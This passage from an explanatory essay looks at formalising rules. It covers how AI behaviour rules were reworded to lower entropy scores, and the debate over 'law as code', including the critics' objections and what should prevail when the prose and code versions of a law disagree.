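| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | Do not infringe anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought | Contain nothing that violates freedom of thought | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
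| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a ban, which probably explains much of the improvement. Most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with torture. Whether a pancake recipe "opposes torture" is debatable, but it certainly doesn't promote torture. The change also weakens the rule. If a user praises torture and the model changes the subject, its answer follows the new rule but breaks the old one. Seven people compared the versions, and most of them found no substantial change in meaning for the revisions in the table. He and colleagues discuss a shift in the torture rule, but they mistakenly describe the revision as stricter.

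To keep the duty, a drafter could add the missing condition: "If the conversation concerns torture, the response must oppose it." The researchers didn't test a wording like this.

Low entropy doesn't show that a rule is good, because a rule that every answer passes also has an entropy of 0. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that the result matches what the rule's author intended. Anyone using it should therefore also test the rule on a few answers it is meant to forbid.

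### The dispute over law as code

Supporters of law as code expect consistent application, earlier discovery of drafting errors, and cheaper compliance. The cost argument is that many firms now pay to interpret and program the same law, and an official formal version would let them share part of that work, though nobody has measured how much. Mowbray and colleagues cite a 2016 industry estimate that financial institutions spend more than 70 billion US dollars a year on compliance.

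Diver, one of the critics, accepts much of the case for using code while drafting laws. Logic checks can find conditions that nobody could ever meet and references to provisions that don't exist, which leaves courts more time for substantive disputes. The resulting law is still ordinary prose that people can argue about as before. Diver's objections concern code that applies the law or advises people on it.

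One objection is that such code fixes the meaning of a rule before any case arises. A court interprets a rule for a particular person in particular circumstances, whereas a programmer must decide in advance which facts matter. In *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*, Blawx's developer, gauntlet173, replies that officials already choose a reading when they apply a law, sometimes without noticing, and that different offices choose differently. Law as code only has to be no worse than current practice, and it at least makes the choice visible.

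Diver answers that people can question an official more easily than a screen. Someone who receives a result from a government website may not realise that it rests on one interpretation, let alone know how to contest it. The robodebt scheme showed that this is a serious concern with automated decisions. It matters less when a company checks its own AI systems, because the company can reject the verdict and look at the rule. But when a program makes decisions about outsiders, such as job applicants, they need to see the interpretation it applied and be able to reach a person who can overrule the decision.

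Critics also worry that lawmakers will drop aims that don't fit into code. Diver argues that the New Zealand team's finding that policy should anticipate machine-checkable rules could encourage this. The team itself thought some legislation was unsuitable for this approach, and Wiles wants to formalise only law that can be formalised and should be executable. He includes tax, data protection and the operation of machines, but excludes constitutional interpretation. These limits help only if lawmakers respect them under pressure to cut costs. Denmark's policy is to prefer unambiguous terms, partly because computers can process them, which shows that the pressure is real.

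The last objection is that exact thresholds encourage people to meet the number and ignore the purpose, as when an employer always answers on the tenth day. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by keeping a general duty alongside the threshold, but they then give up some of the consistency and savings that supporters promised.

### When the two versions differ

Even careful drafters will sometimes publish prose and code that disagree, so the law has to determine which one prevails. Perron and Logie treat the code as a kind of guidance to be read alongside the official text, so the prose prevails. The New Zealand team hoped people could rely equally on both. Mowbray and colleagues argue that code will have its full effect only if governments stand by its conclusions. At the least, they say, nobody should suffer for relying on an official result.

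Canada has statutes in two equally official versions, English and French, which courts read together. This is a limited precedent for writing rules in both English and code, since few judges could compare an English sentence with a program in the same way.

Diver argues that code should never have legal effect. If it did, a judge who found a gap in it would write a judgment in prose, and a programmer, probably employed by the government, would have to interpret that judgment to turn it into code. Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future* reports that legal researchers in New Zealand also oppose parliaments passing code as law. They warned that it would weaken the judiciary and give the government too much power, though they support other uses of law as code.

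Suppose the prose of the recruitment rule gives the employer until Tuesday to answer an objection, but the official program mishandles a public holiday and displays Wednesday. The employer follows the program and answers on Wednesday. If the prose always prevails, the employer is punished for trusting the government. If the code prevails, a programming error weakens the applicant's rights without any vote by lawmakers.

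The fairest solution seems to be letting the prose prevail but protecting the employer from a penalty, which is the minimum that Mowbray and colleagues propose. The answer still counts as late, so the applicant keeps any right that depends on the deadline, such as having the post held open. The government then corrects the program and publishes the date of the change, so later auditors know which version the employer saw.
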